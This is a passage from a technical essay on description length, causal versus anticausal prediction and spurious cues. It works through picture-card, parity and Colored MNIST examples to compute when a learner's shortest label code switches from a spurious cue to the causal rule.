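A program that computes this needs a routine for $P(Y)$, a routine for $P(S \mid Y)$, and some instructions for multiplying, adding and dividing. The instructions are the same for all distributions, so

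$$K(P(Y \mid S)) \stackrel{+}{\le} K(P(Y)) + K(P(S \mid Y)).$$

This inversion bound has a short derivation and is not a named theorem. The derivation applies one step of Janzing and Schölkopf's proof of the factor of two to the label and the cue alone.

The right-hand side doesn't contain $X$ or the mechanism $P(Y \mid X)$. Someone who knows how common each label is and how the label affects the cue can predict the label from the cue, however complicated the process that produces the label. Describing $P(Y)$ takes only about seven bits for a yes-or-no label, so if a simple process turns the label into the cue, there is always a short rule for predicting the label from the cue.

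The argument works only if we fix the accuracy. If the program had to return probabilities to any requested accuracy, as in Janzing and Steudel's first definition, $P(Y)$ might be very complex. Suppose species number 1 appears on half the cards, number 2 on a quarter, number 3 on an eighth, and so on. The binary digits of the probability of the label "water" then encode the naturalist's list, with a 1 for each water animal and a 0 for each land animal. A program that could return all the digits would have to describe the whole list.

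How accurate does $P(Y)$ have to be? If the true probability of "yes" is $p$ and our value for it is off by a small amount $\delta$, the prediction from the cue is off by at most about

$$\frac{\delta}{4p(1-p)}.$$

For a label that is "yes" half the time, this is $\delta$. For a label that is "yes" one time in a hundred, it is about 25 times $\delta$, so we need about five more bits to reach the same accuracy. We also need the cue's probabilities to have small relative error, because they affect the prediction only through their ratio under the two labels.

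The bound is exact for the picture cards, where both sides equal seven bits, but loose for the bell curves, where it allows 30 bits for a sigmoid that needs only 20.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) recommend computing predictions this way in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, though for a different reason. They point out that machine learning very often predicts causes from effects. In handwriting recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 leads to the hand movements that produce the image. They suggest modeling how digits produce images and then applying Bayes' rule, because that model remains valid when some digits become more common. None of the inputs in this task causes the label, so a learner that predicted only from causal parents would have no inputs to use.

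With more than two labels, $P(Y)$ can take many more bits. Schölkopf and colleagues give an example in which the effect is a continuous cause plus uniform noise. If the cause is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the noise between −1 and 1, the average effect for a given cause is a straight line. But the average cause for a given effect is a line that bends near both ends, and we need to know the range of the cause to place the bends.

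The range in that example takes only two numbers to specify. Janzing and Schölkopf consider a cause whose distribution has a few sharp peaks at arbitrary places among 120 positions, and an effect in which a random walk has spread those peaks out. If the cause takes exactly four of the 120 values, the rule for recovering it has to list those four, which takes about 23 bits for a typical choice, while the forward rule needs only the step probability and the number of steps. This can't happen with a yes-or-no label, because its distribution adds only one number to the rule for recovering it.

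### A causal rule of any length

The bound leaves open how much longer the causal rule can be, and under the postulate there is no limit. To see why, suppose the card publisher now has $m$ equally common species, and the naturalist's list is an arbitrary half of them. The painter works as before, painting the wrong background on one card in ten. Both sender and receiver know $m$.

There are $\binom{m}{m/2}$ possible lists. Because there are fewer short programs than lists, fewer than one list in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than $\log_2 \binom{m}{m/2}$. So for a typical list, the two rules have roughly the following lengths.

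| Number of species | Rule that uses the animal | Rule that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 bits | 7 bits |
| 64 | 61 bits | 7 bits |
| 1,024 | 1,019 bits | 7 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,566 bits | 7 bits |

These distributions also satisfy the postulate. The mechanisms for the animals and for the background take a fixed number of bits, so the causal total is the length of the list plus a constant. We can read the list off the joint distribution, since it determines which animals go with which label, so the joint description can't be shorter than the list's by more than a constant. The two sides are therefore equal up to a constant for every $m$. The other mechanisms are so simple that they can share at most a constant amount of information with the naturalist's list.

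In this family, the order that starts from the background is as short as the causal order, but we can change the painter to make the causal order strictly shorter. Suppose the brightness of the background follows a bell curve around 7 for "water" and around 3 for "land", with the same parameters as before. For 1,024 species, the causal order now takes 1,019 + 30 = 1,049 bits. Starting from the brightness takes 1,069 bits: 30 for its distribution, 20 for the label given the brightness and 1,019 for the animal given the label. The causal order is 20 bits shorter, but predicting the label from its cause takes 1,019 bits, compared with 20 for predicting it from the cue.

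If the naturalist never makes mistakes, the causal rule violates faithfulness. If the naturalist instead writes the wrong label on one card in twenty, the causal rule takes seven more bits, the family also satisfies faithfulness, and the gap still grows without limit.

The construction shows what the postulate allows, but not how long real causal rules are. A zoologist might well find a rule for water animals that is much shorter than an arbitrary list. The postulate also allows the opposite case. If the naturalist follows a simple rule, while the painter has 1,024 backgrounds and assigns half of them to each label by an arbitrary list, then the rule that uses the background is the long one.

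### The same gap for individual strings

Perhaps the algorithmic Markov condition, which is about strings and not distributions, says more about a particular column of labels. Let $x$, $y$ and $s$ be three strings, such as the complete columns of animals, labels and backgrounds. For a chain, the condition reads

$$K(x,y,s) \stackrel{+}{=} K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) + K(s \mid y^*).$$

By the definition of algorithmic mutual information,

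$$K(y \mid x^*) \stackrel{+}{=} K(y) - I(x:y), \qquad K(y \mid s^*) \stackrel{+}{=} K(y) - I(s:y).$$

So the better string for predicting $y$ is whichever shares more information with it. (A real receiver has $x$ and not its shortest program $x^*$, but Ebtekar and colleagues note that the difference this makes is at worst logarithmic in the length of $x$.)

The Markov condition implies that $x$ and $s$ share no more information with each other than either shares with $y$. Janzing and Schölkopf prove an inequality of this kind, which corresponds to the fact that information can't increase as it passes along a chain. But the condition doesn't determine whether $I(x:y)$ or $I(s:y)$ is larger.

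For instance, let $x$ be 100 random bits, let $y$ be a copy of $x$ followed by 900 new random bits, and let $s$ be a copy of the last 800 bits of $y$. The chain satisfies the condition. Describing $y$ takes 900 more bits given $x$, but only 200 given $s$. If $s$ copies just the last 50 bits, the condition still holds, but describing $y$ takes 950 more bits given $s$, so $x$ is the better predictor.

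Even a direct cause need not have a large overlap with its effect. Janzing and Schölkopf warn that two strings with no arrow between them can share more information than two strings joined by an arrow, if information travels by more than one path. Suppose a 200-bit string passes its first half to one string and its second half to another, and these two together produce $y$. Then $y$ shares 100 bits with each parent but 200 bits with its grandparent.

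The length of the mechanism comes into the string version too. Janzing and Schölkopf quote a theorem which implies that, if $x$ and $y$ come from a joint distribution $P$, then on average

$$I(x:y) \stackrel{+}{\ge} I(X;Y) - K(P),$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is the ordinary statistical mutual information. They explain that describing a statistical dependence can take more bits than knowing it would save. In a run of cards, the animals carry one bit of statistical information per label, but $K(P)$ is at least about as large as the naturalist's list. The theorem therefore guarantees a saving only when there are more cards than there are bits in the list.

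### Programs that are short but slow

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a predictor with a short description may be too slow to use. Computing causes from effects can be much slower than computing effects from causes. Janzing describes a noisy network of logic gates with independent input bits, where the probability of an output given the input is easy to compute but the probability of an input given the output is not. Janzing and Schölkopf describe this inverse problem as NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

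The difficulty comes from the number of possible causes, because Bayes' rule sums over all of them. A circuit with 100 input bits has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs. A yes-or-no label has only two possible values, so we evaluate the cue's mechanism twice and divide. With a thousand labels we evaluate it a thousand times, which is still fast if a single evaluation is fast.

However, a short predictor might not be fast. Suppose the cue is the label encrypted with a public key, with random padding added so that the same label looks different each time. A computer can produce this cue quickly, and a short program can recover the label by trying every possible padding, but this would take far too long. A fast program would need the private key, whose bits the inversion bound doesn't count. Janzing and Schölkopf similarly use encrypted text as an example of a causal connection that no efficient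 statistical test is likely to detect. So the objection about running time is correct for cues like this one. It matters little when the cue is a pond or a meadow, because we can look up the probability of the background for each label immediately.

We could also build a time limit into the definition of complexity. Janzing and Schölkopf mention that this makes complexity computable, but that the information in $x$ about $y$ then no longer equals the information in $y$ about $x$. The argument about strings relies on that symmetry, so it would need reworking. A time limit alone also wouldn't shorten the naturalist's list.

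### A predictor that uses every input

Comparing the animal with the background might seem artificial, since a learner has both and can use both. With unlimited data, the length of the rule no longer matters and the best predictor is $P(Y \mid X, S)$. For the chain this is

$$P(y \mid x, s) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P(s \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\,P(s \mid y')}.$$

So the best predictor contains the causal mechanism, as the objection suggests, but it also contains the mechanism of the cue. If the naturalist mislabels one card in twenty, a card showing an animal from the water list is labeled "water" with probability 95%. That probability falls to about 68% if the background is a meadow and rises to over 99% if it is a pond. Someone who ignored the background would make worse predictions, as long as the painter kept the same habits. The background becomes useless only if the naturalist never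 makes mistakes, because then the animal determines the label.

In a larger graph, we need only the label's Markov blanket to predict the label as well as possible. The blanket consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. *Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction* (Blöbaum and Shimizu, 2017) stresses the difference between the label and the prediction of it. Every input that a predictor uses is a cause of the prediction, even if it is an effect of the label. If none of the variables cause the label, changing the inputs can change the prediction but not the label.

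With unlimited data, we could get the causal mechanism by hiding the cue and giving the learner only the causes, since $P(Y \mid X)$ would then be the best available predictor. With a finite sample, Schölkopf and colleagues point out, a learner may select a simple function that fits well where the training inputs are common and badly elsewhere. If nearly all the water animals in the sample are fish, "has fins" is a short rule that gets most of the cards right but mislabels the frogs.

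## A worked example in bits where the label causes the cue

Comparing whole codes, rather than single rules, is easier with an example where we can compute every length by hand. Let $X$ be a string of 100 fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s. The label $Y$ is the parity of the bits at ten fixed positions, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s and 0 otherwise. The cue $S$ is a copy of the label that random noise flips with probability 0.1. This is the chain $X \to Y \to S$ again.

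The receiver doesn't know which ten positions matter. There are

$$\binom{100}{10} = 17{,}310{,}309{,}456{,}440$$

possibilities, so naming the right one takes $\log_2$ of that number, which is 43.98 bits, or about 44. This is the usual convention for a finite set of rules with no favorites, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use it too. As with the naturalist's lists, very few lists of positions have a much shorter description.

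We count no bits for anything else, including saying that the label is a parity, which input is the cue, and what the noise rates are. In a real code each of these would take a few bits, and the final part of the example counts some of them.

Parity is convenient because it has no short approximation. If we leave out one of the ten positions, or replace it with another, the new parity agrees with the label exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing. So we need the whole list to learn anything about the label from $X$. (On the picture cards, by contrast, "has fins" was a short rule that got most of the labels right.) Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) build training data for neural networks from the same kind of function in *Complexity Matters*. In one of their datasets, the label is the parity of ten bits, and the parity of four other bits agrees with it 90% of the time. However, they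 measure a rule's complexity by how long training takes to find it, not by its length in bits.

### Describing the inputs, the label and the cue

In the causal order, $P(X)$ is 100 fair coins and takes no bits. $P(Y \mid X)$ takes 44 bits for the list of positions. $P(S \mid Y)$ is a copy with a known noise rate, so it takes none. The total is 44 bits.

Suppose we treat $X$ and $S$ together as "the data" and describe them before the label $Y$. $P(X)$ still takes no bits. But $S$ agrees with the parity of the ten bits nine times in ten, so describing $P(S \mid X)$ requires naming the ten positions. We then have to name them again to describe $P(Y \mid X, S)$, because $Y$ is the parity of the same ten bits. The total is 88 bits.

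The second copy of the list is redundant, because a receiver who has read $P(S \mid X)$ already knows it. The algorithmic mutual information of these two conditionals is therefore 44 bits.

There are six possible orders for three variables.

| Order | First factor | Second factor | Third factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X, Y, S$ (causal) | 0 | 44 | 0 | 44 bits |
| $Y, X, S$ | 0 | 44 | 0 | 44 bits |
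| $Y, S, X$ | 0 | 0 | 44 | 44 bits |
| $S, Y, X$ (reversed chain) | 0 | 0 | 44 | 44 bits |
| $X, S, Y$ | 0 | 44 | 44 | 88 bits |
| $S, X, Y$ | 0 | 44 | 44 | 88 bits |

The two long orders are the ones that end with the label. Without the label, we can relate the cue to $X$ only through the ten positions. Once we have described the label, the cue depends on nothing else.

The reversed chain $S, Y, X$ ties with the causal order because the list appears in it only once. $P(S)$ is a fair coin, and $P(Y \mid S)$ copies $S$ but flips it one time in ten. $P(X \mid Y)$ needs the list because it is uniform over all strings whose bits at the ten listed positions have parity matching $Y$. Unlike in the bell-curve example, nothing has to be repeated, because the parity of any ten fair coin flips is a fair coin flip, so $P(Y)$ contains no information about the list.

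So Marx and Vreeken's rule of choosing the factorization with the lowest complexity would reject the orders that put the label last, but it could not distinguish $X \to Y \to S$ from $S \to Y \to X$. The data don't distinguish them either, since every order takes an average of 100.469 bits per example.

### Describing only the labels

Now suppose the receiver has $X$ and $S$ for every example and needs only the labels. We can send the parity rule, which takes 44 bits and then nothing per example, because it gets every label right. Or we can tell the receiver to use the cue. This takes no bits for the rule, as the inversion bound would lead us to expect when both $P(Y)$ and $P(S \mid Y)$ are free. Each label that matches its cue then costs 0.152 bits and each label that doesn't costs 3.322 bits, for an average of

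$$0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

The two codes are equally long when $0.469N = 43.98$, or $N = 93.8$. The cue's label code takes 43.6 bits with 93 examples and 44.1 bits with 94. So the cue gives the shorter label code for up to 93 examples, even though the causal rule makes no mistakes and no other order describes the joint distribution in fewer bits than the causal order.

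These are averages, and a particular dataset may switch earlier or later. Among 94 examples we expect 9.4 mismatches between label and cue. The cue's code takes about 33 bits if there are six mismatches and about 52 if there are twelve.

The cue can give a shorter code than the causal parity rule even when there is enough data to find the rule's ten positions. A wrong list of positions gets each label right with probability one half, so the chance that it fits $N$ labels is $2^{-N}$. After 60 examples, the expected number of wrong lists that still fit is about 0.000015. Anyone who knew that the label was a parity of ten bits could therefore be almost certain which ten, given enough computing time to search. Yet at this point the cue's code averages only 28 bits, compared with 44 for the parity rule.

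Yang and colleagues define a shortcut more strictly, as a rule that is shorter than the intended one and agrees with it on every training example. By that definition the cue stops being a shortcut at its first mismatch, which comes on average at the tenth example. But a learner that must fit every label can still use the cue if it adds a list of exceptions. The list takes roughly as many bits as the label code, which uses 0.469 bits per example, so requiring a perfect fit would not move the crossover much.

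With more than 94 examples, the parity rule always gives the shortest code. Adding the cue can't shorten the code further, because the rule leaves no uncertainty about the label.

### When one label in four is wrong

Real labels usually contain some mistakes or depend on things the inputs don't record. Suppose noise flips the parity one time in four to give the label $Y$, and the cue then copies this noisy label with one flip in ten, as before. The joint description lengths in the table stay the same, because noise rates add no bits and the list appears as many times in each order as before.

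These noise rates come from Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits. They label each image by whether its digit is below 5, then flip the label with probability 0.25. They color the image red or green to match the resulting label, except for 10% of images in one training environment and 20% in the other.

The parity rule is now right only 75% of the time, so it leaves $H(Y \mid X) = 0.811$ bits per label. The cue still leaves 0.469 bits. A rule that uses both should do better than either, and we can calculate how much better from the odds.

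The parity is right three times for every time it is wrong, so it gives odds of 3 to 1 for the value it predicts. The cue gives odds of 9 to 1. Given the label, the errors of the parity and the cue are independent, and the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so we can multiply the odds. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), which studies how to combine stable features with unstable ones, relies on the same condition of independence given the label. (The condition matters. If the label were the parity of two fair coins, each coin alone would give even odds, and multiplying them would still give even odds, although the two coins together determine the label.)

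There are two cases:

- The parity and the cue agree. This happens when both are right, with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.675$, or both wrong, with probability $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$, which makes 0.70 in all. The odds are $3 \times 9 = 27$ to 1, so the shared prediction is right with probability 27/28, or 96.4%. The remaining uncertainty is 0.222 bits.
- The parity and the cue disagree, with probability 0.30. The odds are 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, in favor of the cue. The remaining uncertainty is 0.811 bits.

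The average is

$$H(Y \mid X, S) = 0.70 \times 0.222 + 0.30 \times 0.811 = 0.399 \text{ bits}.$$

We can check this another way. The parity and the label's cue disagree 30% of the time, so $H(S \mid X) = 0.881$. Describing $Y$ and then $S$ takes as many bits as describing $S$ and then $Y$, so we again get $0.811 + 0.469 - 0.881 = 0.399$.

The average lengths of the three label codes are as follows, with the rule included.

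| Examples | Parity rule: $44 + 0.811N$ | Cue: $0.469N$ | Both: $44 + 0.399N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 bits | 47 bits | 84 bits |
| 300 | 287 bits | 141 bits | 164 bits |
| 1,000 | 855 bits | 469 bits | 443 bits |
| 10,000 | 8,157 bits | 4,690 bits | 4,034 bits |

The cue alone gives the shortest code for up to about 630 examples. Beyond that, the rule that uses both inputs gives the shortest code, because the 0.070 bits it saves on each label add up to more than 44 bits ($43.98/0.0700 \approx 630$).

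The parity rule alone never gives the shortest code. It takes 44 more bits to describe than the cue and leaves more uncertainty about each label, so the gap between their code lengths grows with every example. It takes as many bits to describe as the combined rule, which predicts better. Beyond about 230 examples, though, its code is shorter than a plain list of the labels at one bit each.

Marty and colleagues describe a "robustness window", a range of dataset sizes in which the shortest code uses only the causal features. For smaller datasets, a simple spurious rule gives the shortest code, and for larger ones, a more complex rule that includes unreliable cues does. In the parity example with exact labels, the window starts at 94 examples and has no upper limit. With one label in four wrong, there is no window.

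### Turning the cue around

Suppose that after training, the way labels produce cues changes, so that the cue is the opposite of the label nine times in ten. The coin flips and the causal mechanism stay the same. The three rules then perform as follows on the noisy labels.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal | Bits per label in training | Bits per label after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
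| Parity | 75% | 75% | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Cue | 90% | 10% | 0.469 | 3.005 |
| Both | 90% | 10% | 0.399 | 2.446 |

With exact labels, the parity rule gets 100% before and after the reversal, while the cue again goes from 90% to 10%.

The combined rule includes the correct list of ten positions, but its accuracy after the reversal is still only 10%. Whenever the parity and the cue disagree, the odds favor the cue, so the combined rule always makes the same prediction as the cue alone. The parity changes only the probability assigned to that prediction, which gives the combined rule a shorter code than the cue alone, both in training and after the reversal. More data therefore doesn't solve the problem here, even though the shortest label code includes the causal mechanism past 630 examples.

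*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports the same behavior in a version of Colored MNIST with two input bits, one for the digit and one for the color. The two training environments have 10% and 20% color noise, and the best predictor on this data always guesses the label that usually goes with the color. When the link between color and label is reversed, this predictor is wrong 90% of the time. Its squared-error loss is then 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the predictor that uses only the digit and 0.5 for one that always answers zero.

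A full neural network behaves much like the two-bit version. Arjovsky and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the colored digits, and their accuracy averaged 87.4% in training and 17.1% after the reversal. Following the color alone would give 85% and 10%, so the networks relied mostly on color but also used a little other information.

Accuracy collapses only if the cue is more reliable than the causal rule. Kamath and colleagues also consider a case where the digit is wrong 10% of the time and the color 20% or 25%. The best predictor on the training data then always guesses the label the digit suggests, so reversing the color doesn't change its guesses. But the color affects its confidence, and its loss after the reversal is 0.28, compared with 0.18 for the predictor that ignores color.

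Someone who has the parity rule can also discover that the cue has reversed, without seeing any new labels. Let $a$ be the unknown probability that the cue matches the label. Since the parity is right 75% of the time, the cue and the parity should agree with probability

$$0.75a + 0.25(1-a).$$

In training, the parity rule and the cue agreed on 70% of the examples, which fits $a = 0.9$. After the reversal they agree on only 30%, so $a$ must now be 0.1, and predicting the opposite of the cue restores 90% accuracy. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* develops this idea into a general method. It proves that even a stable predictor barely better than chance is enough to relearn the unstable one, provided the two are independent given the label and there are enough unlabeled examples. But the method needs a separate stable predictor, and with fewer than 630 examples, the shortest label code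 for the noisy labels doesn't include the parity rule.

### The crossover formula

Both crossovers in the example are instances of one formula. Take a short rule and a longer one that predicts better on the training distribution. Let $L$ be the length of each rule and $b$ the average number of bits it needs per label. The longer rule begins to give the shorter label code at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{long}} - L_{\text{short}}}{b_{\text{short}} - b_{\text{long}}}.$$

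The numerator is the number of extra bits in the longer rule, and the denominator is the number of bits it saves per example. If the longer rule saves nothing, there is no crossover, and the shorter rule always gives the smaller total number of bits.

The numerator depends on the rules and on the language in which we write them. If the ten positions lay among 1,000 coin flips instead of 100, naming them would take 78 bits, and the crossover for exact labels would rise from 94 to 166, which is less than double. Making the cue harder to read lowers the crossover. If the cue is the parity of four bits, as in the data of Qiu and colleagues, and we have to find those four among another 100, naming them takes 22 bits. This reduces the gap between the rules to 22 bits and the crossover to 47 examples.

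We can also count the bits we left out. With exact labels, if the cue rule needs seven bits to state its noise rate and seven more to identify the cue among the 101 inputs, the crossover falls to about 65. With noisy labels, the cue rule and the combined rule both need those 14 bits, so they cancel. The combined rule also needs the parity's error rate, and if that takes another seven bits, the crossover rises from about 630 to about 730. Counting these bits moves the crossovers but doesn't change which rules win on either side of them.

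Other measures of complexity can replace bits, but the result may then depend on arbitrary choices. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) considers linear models with more parameters than examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the standard training method finds the one with the smallest weights. In a numerical version by Arjovsky and colleagues, the label is a million times a combination of the causal inputs, and the cue is about a million times the label. Predicting from the causes takes weights of size $10^6$, while predicting from the cue takes weights of about $10^{-6}$, so training selects the rule that uses the cue. But this result depends on the units. If we recorded the cue in units $10^{12}$ times larger, its weights would also have size $10^6$ and the advantage would disappear. This change of units would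 add only a few bits to a written description of the rule.

The denominator depends on the training distribution. When each rule gives the true probabilities for the inputs it uses, the saving is the difference between two conditional entropies. For the step from the cue to both inputs, it is $H(Y \mid S) - H(Y \mid X, S)$, the information that $X$ adds about the label once the cue is known. A rule with the wrong probabilities also incurs the penalty that Marty and colleagues separate from the entropy. They point out that reaching the longer rule takes more data when the gap in complexity is larger, and less data when the longer rule's advantage in prediction is larger. The trained networks they measured switched rules at close to the predicted dataset sizes.

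In the parity example, small changes in the cue's reliability shift the crossover substantially. The table keeps the list at 44 bits and counts everything else as zero bits.

| Cue flipped in training | Exact labels: cue to parity rule | 25% label noise: cue to both |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 examples | 358 examples |
| 10% | 94 examples | 628 examples |
| 5% | 154 examples | 1,180 examples |
| 1% | 544 examples | 5,617 examples |

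Label noise makes the crossover later because the causal rule then adds less to what the cue already provides. If the cue never failed in training, the rule would save no bits per example, and no amount of data from the same distribution would offset the 44 bits.

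## Other ways a cue can be tied to the label, and cues longer than the causal rule

On the picture cards and in the parity example, the label produced the cue, but this rarely happens in photographs. A duck's characteristics explain both why it is on a pond and why people call it a water animal. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of cues that mislead trained models, gives the same account of a well-known dataset of landbirds and waterbirds. Such a cue can offer just as short a rule as one that the label produces, but it may not stay in the best predictor as data accumulate.

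### When the cue and the label share a cause

This example keeps the 100 coin flips, the parity of ten unknown positions, and a label that differs from the parity one time in four. The cue $S$ now copies the parity instead of the label, with one error in twenty. The graph is $Y \leftarrow X \to S$, so forcing the label to change would not change the cue.

The rule "follow the cue" still takes no bits to describe. The cue matches the label when both copies of the parity are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

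$$0.95 \times 0.75 + 0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.725.$$

That leaves 0.849 bits per label. The parity rule leaves 0.811 bits but takes 44 bits to describe, so it saves 0.037 bits per label and gives the shorter label code after about 1,180 examples.

A cue that copied the label with 5% errors had exactly the same crossover as one that copied the parity. In both cases, the saving is the entropy of a 27.5% disagreement rate minus 0.811 bits, because a cue that copies the label disagrees with the parity as often as a cue that copies the parity disagrees with the label.

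The two cases differ past the crossover. Janzing and Schölkopf state the causal Markov condition, a basic assumption of causal inference, as the principle that once we know all the direct causes of something, anything that is not one of its effects adds no information about it. Here the cue is not an effect of the label, so $H(Y \mid X, S) = H(Y \mid X) = 0.811$, and the best rule that uses both inputs is the parity rule. For any dataset of more than 1,180 examples, the shortest label code uses only the causal parents. If the cue later becomes the opposite of the parity 19 times in 20, its accuracy drops from 72.5% to 27.5%, while the parity rule stays at 75%.

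All this assumes the cue makes some errors. If the cue copies the parity perfectly, it leaves the same 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label as the parity rule does, so the 44-bit list of positions is not worth including, however much data there is.

In the causal order, the joint description takes 88 bits because both $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(S \mid X)$ contain the list of ten positions. If we describe the label first, then the cue, then $X$, we need the list only once and the total is 44 bits, so the postulate would reject the true graph. Janzing and Schölkopf would suspect a further causal link. The natural candidate is an intermediate variable that holds the parity, with arrows from $X$ to it and from it to both the label and the cue. Adding this variable brings the causal total down to 44 bits. But the label's direct cause is then the intermediate variable, which is not among the inputs,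 and the cue is a nearly perfect copy of it. The label codes are the same for either graph.

### When the shared cause is not among the inputs

The Markov condition removes the cue only if we know all the direct causes. Suppose two hospitals each stamp their own marker on their scans, and seriously ill patients mostly go to one of the hospitals. Severity then affects both the marker and the diagnosis, so the graph is marker ← severity → diagnosis. The survey lists hospital identifiers among the features that models have relied on to diagnose pneumonia or dementia.

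A rule that uses the marker needs only the disease rate at each hospital, which takes about 14 bits if each rate takes seven. Unless the rest of the scan shows exactly how ill the patient is, the marker adds information to it. More scans from the same two hospitals won't change this. With enough data, the shortest label code therefore uses both the marker and the rest of the scan, just as it would if the diagnosis had produced the marker.

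Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give an example with product reviews. The task is to predict from a review's text how many readers will vote it helpful. People who buy books may write more upbeat reviews and also hand out more helpful votes. If the type of product is not an input, an upbeat tone then predicts votes without earning any. (Tone might also have a real effect, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review. Veitch and colleagues call the association "purely spurious" only if the tone and the parts of the text unaffected by it give all the information about the label that the text can give.)

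A hidden common cause can also make the causal rule unreliable. Suppose a hidden condition reverses the label in a quarter of the training examples, so the parity rule is 75% accurate. If the condition is present in 60% of examples elsewhere, the rule's accuracy falls to 40%. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) concludes that, when inputs and label have a hidden common cause, looking for one predictor that is best everywhere makes no sense without further assumptions. One helpful assumption, which the reversing condition violates, is that the hidden cause adds something to the label without changing how the label depends on the inputs.

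### When someone selects the examples

A cue can also match the label without any causal connection between them, direct or indirect. Suppose the labels are exact again and $S$ is a fair coin flip independent of $X$ and $Y$. Whoever assembles the dataset keeps every example where $S$ matches the label, but only one in nine of the others. Out of 1,800 examples, they keep the 900 or so that match and about 100 that don't. The cue then matches the label in about 90% of the examples kept.

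The graph has an arrow from $X$ to $Y$, and arrows from both $Y$ and $S$ to a variable that records whether the example stays in the dataset. Since both labels survive at the same rate, the bits of $X$ are still fair coin flips. The selected data therefore have exactly the distribution in which the label causes the cue with 10% flips:

$$P(x, y, s \mid \text{kept}) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) \times \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } s = y \\ 0.1 & \text{if } s \ne y. \end{cases}$$

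Everything we calculate from this distribution is the same as before, including the crossover at 94 examples. With 25% label noise, the same selection reproduces the other crossover, at about 630 examples. No measure of length computed from the distribution, and no statistical test on the selected examples, can distinguish selection from causation here.

The difference appears on new, unfiltered examples. The cue still matches the label 90% of the time if the label produces it, but only 50% of the time if selection produced the match. With noisy labels, the combined rule always makes the same guess as the cue, so in the selection case its accuracy falls to 50%, while the parity rule's stays at 75%. The combined rule is also overconfident, and needs 1.42 bits per label, compared with one for random guessing.

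Veitch and colleagues describe a training set that includes only movies with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror movies do, then being a horror movie predicts a high score in the training set but not among movies in general. The survey calls correlations like this "sampling-induced" and gives the example of a set of bird pictures in which only the waterbirds have a photographer's signature. It calls correlations such as the one between ducks and ponds "world-induced".

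Janzing and Schölkopf's advice to suspect selection when no causal graph satisfies the postulate doesn't help here, because the chain $X \to Y \to S$ satisfies it perfectly on the selected coin flips. Selection does leave a trace if it favors one label. Suppose the labels are exact and half of the examples with label 1 go missing. Strings whose ten bits have odd parity are then rarer than the others, so we need the list of positions to describe $P(X)$ and again to describe $P(Y \mid X)$. Describing the distributions in causal order therefore takes 88 bits when 44 are enough. Even then, someone applying the postulate might not think of selection, because describing the label first takes only the 44 bits plus a few for the label's frequency. They would probably conclude that $Y$ causes $X$.

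How to remove a cue also depends on how it came to be tied to the label. Veitch and colleagues show that if the association is purely spurious and comes from selection, a good predictor's output should be unrelated to the cue *among examples with the same label*. If the association comes from a hidden common cause, the output should be unrelated to the cue overall. These two requirements are generally incompatible. In the selected data with noisy labels, the parity and the cue agree 70% of the time, so requiring no overall relation would rule out the parity rule, even though it is the one that works on unfiltered examples.

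### A cue that takes more bits than the causal rule

Every cue so far has been easier to describe than the list of ten positions. Now suppose that a coin flip assigns each of 500 identity codes in a bank to one of the two labels. A clerk reads each example's noisy label and stamps the example with an unused code assigned to that label, reusing codes only when the bank runs out.

The graph is the familiar chain $X \to Y \to S$, and the cue is now perfect, since the code settles the label every time. But using it requires a table of 500 arbitrary yes-or-no entries, which takes 500 bits. The parity rule takes 44 bits and leaves 0.811 bits per label, so the two are equally long when

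$$44 + 0.811N = 500,$$

or at about 560 examples.

| Examples | Plain list of labels | Parity rule | Table of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 125 bits | 500 bits |
| 400 | 400 bits | 368 bits | 500 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 855 bits | 500 bits |

Below about 230 examples, a plain list of the labels is shorter than either rule. From there to about 560, the causal rule gives the shortest label code, although the spurious cue is far more accurate. This range is a robustness window of the kind that Marty and colleagues describe. Above it, the table gives the shortest label code, and including the parity rule as well would add 44 bits for no benefit, because the codes already determine the label. The table no longer helps predict the label if a different clerk takes over with a different bank of codes.

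A larger bank widens the window. With 5,000 codes, the table needs about 6,100 examples to beat the parity rule. If every example has a unique code, as with patient numbers, the table grows by one bit for each new label and never beats a plain list of the labels.

The clerk's habit of using up the bank matters because codes that came up at random would probably start repeating within the first thirty or so examples. A sender could then describe only the codes that actually occur, using one bit for each new code and nothing for repeats. Among 300 examples we expect about 226 different codes, so this partial table takes 226 bits, compared with 287 for the parity rule. On average, it would take fewer bits than the parity rule at every dataset size. A partial table is useless for a code that hasn't appeared yet, but that adds no bits to the label code. How well a long cue protects the causal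 rule therefore depends on whether the cue can be learned in pieces, as a table of codes can but a list of ten parity positions can't.

### When every input is an effect of the label

In Schölkopf and colleagues' terms, *causal* prediction means predicting an effect from its cause, and *anticausal* prediction means predicting a cause from its effect. In a purely anticausal problem, no input is a parent of the label.

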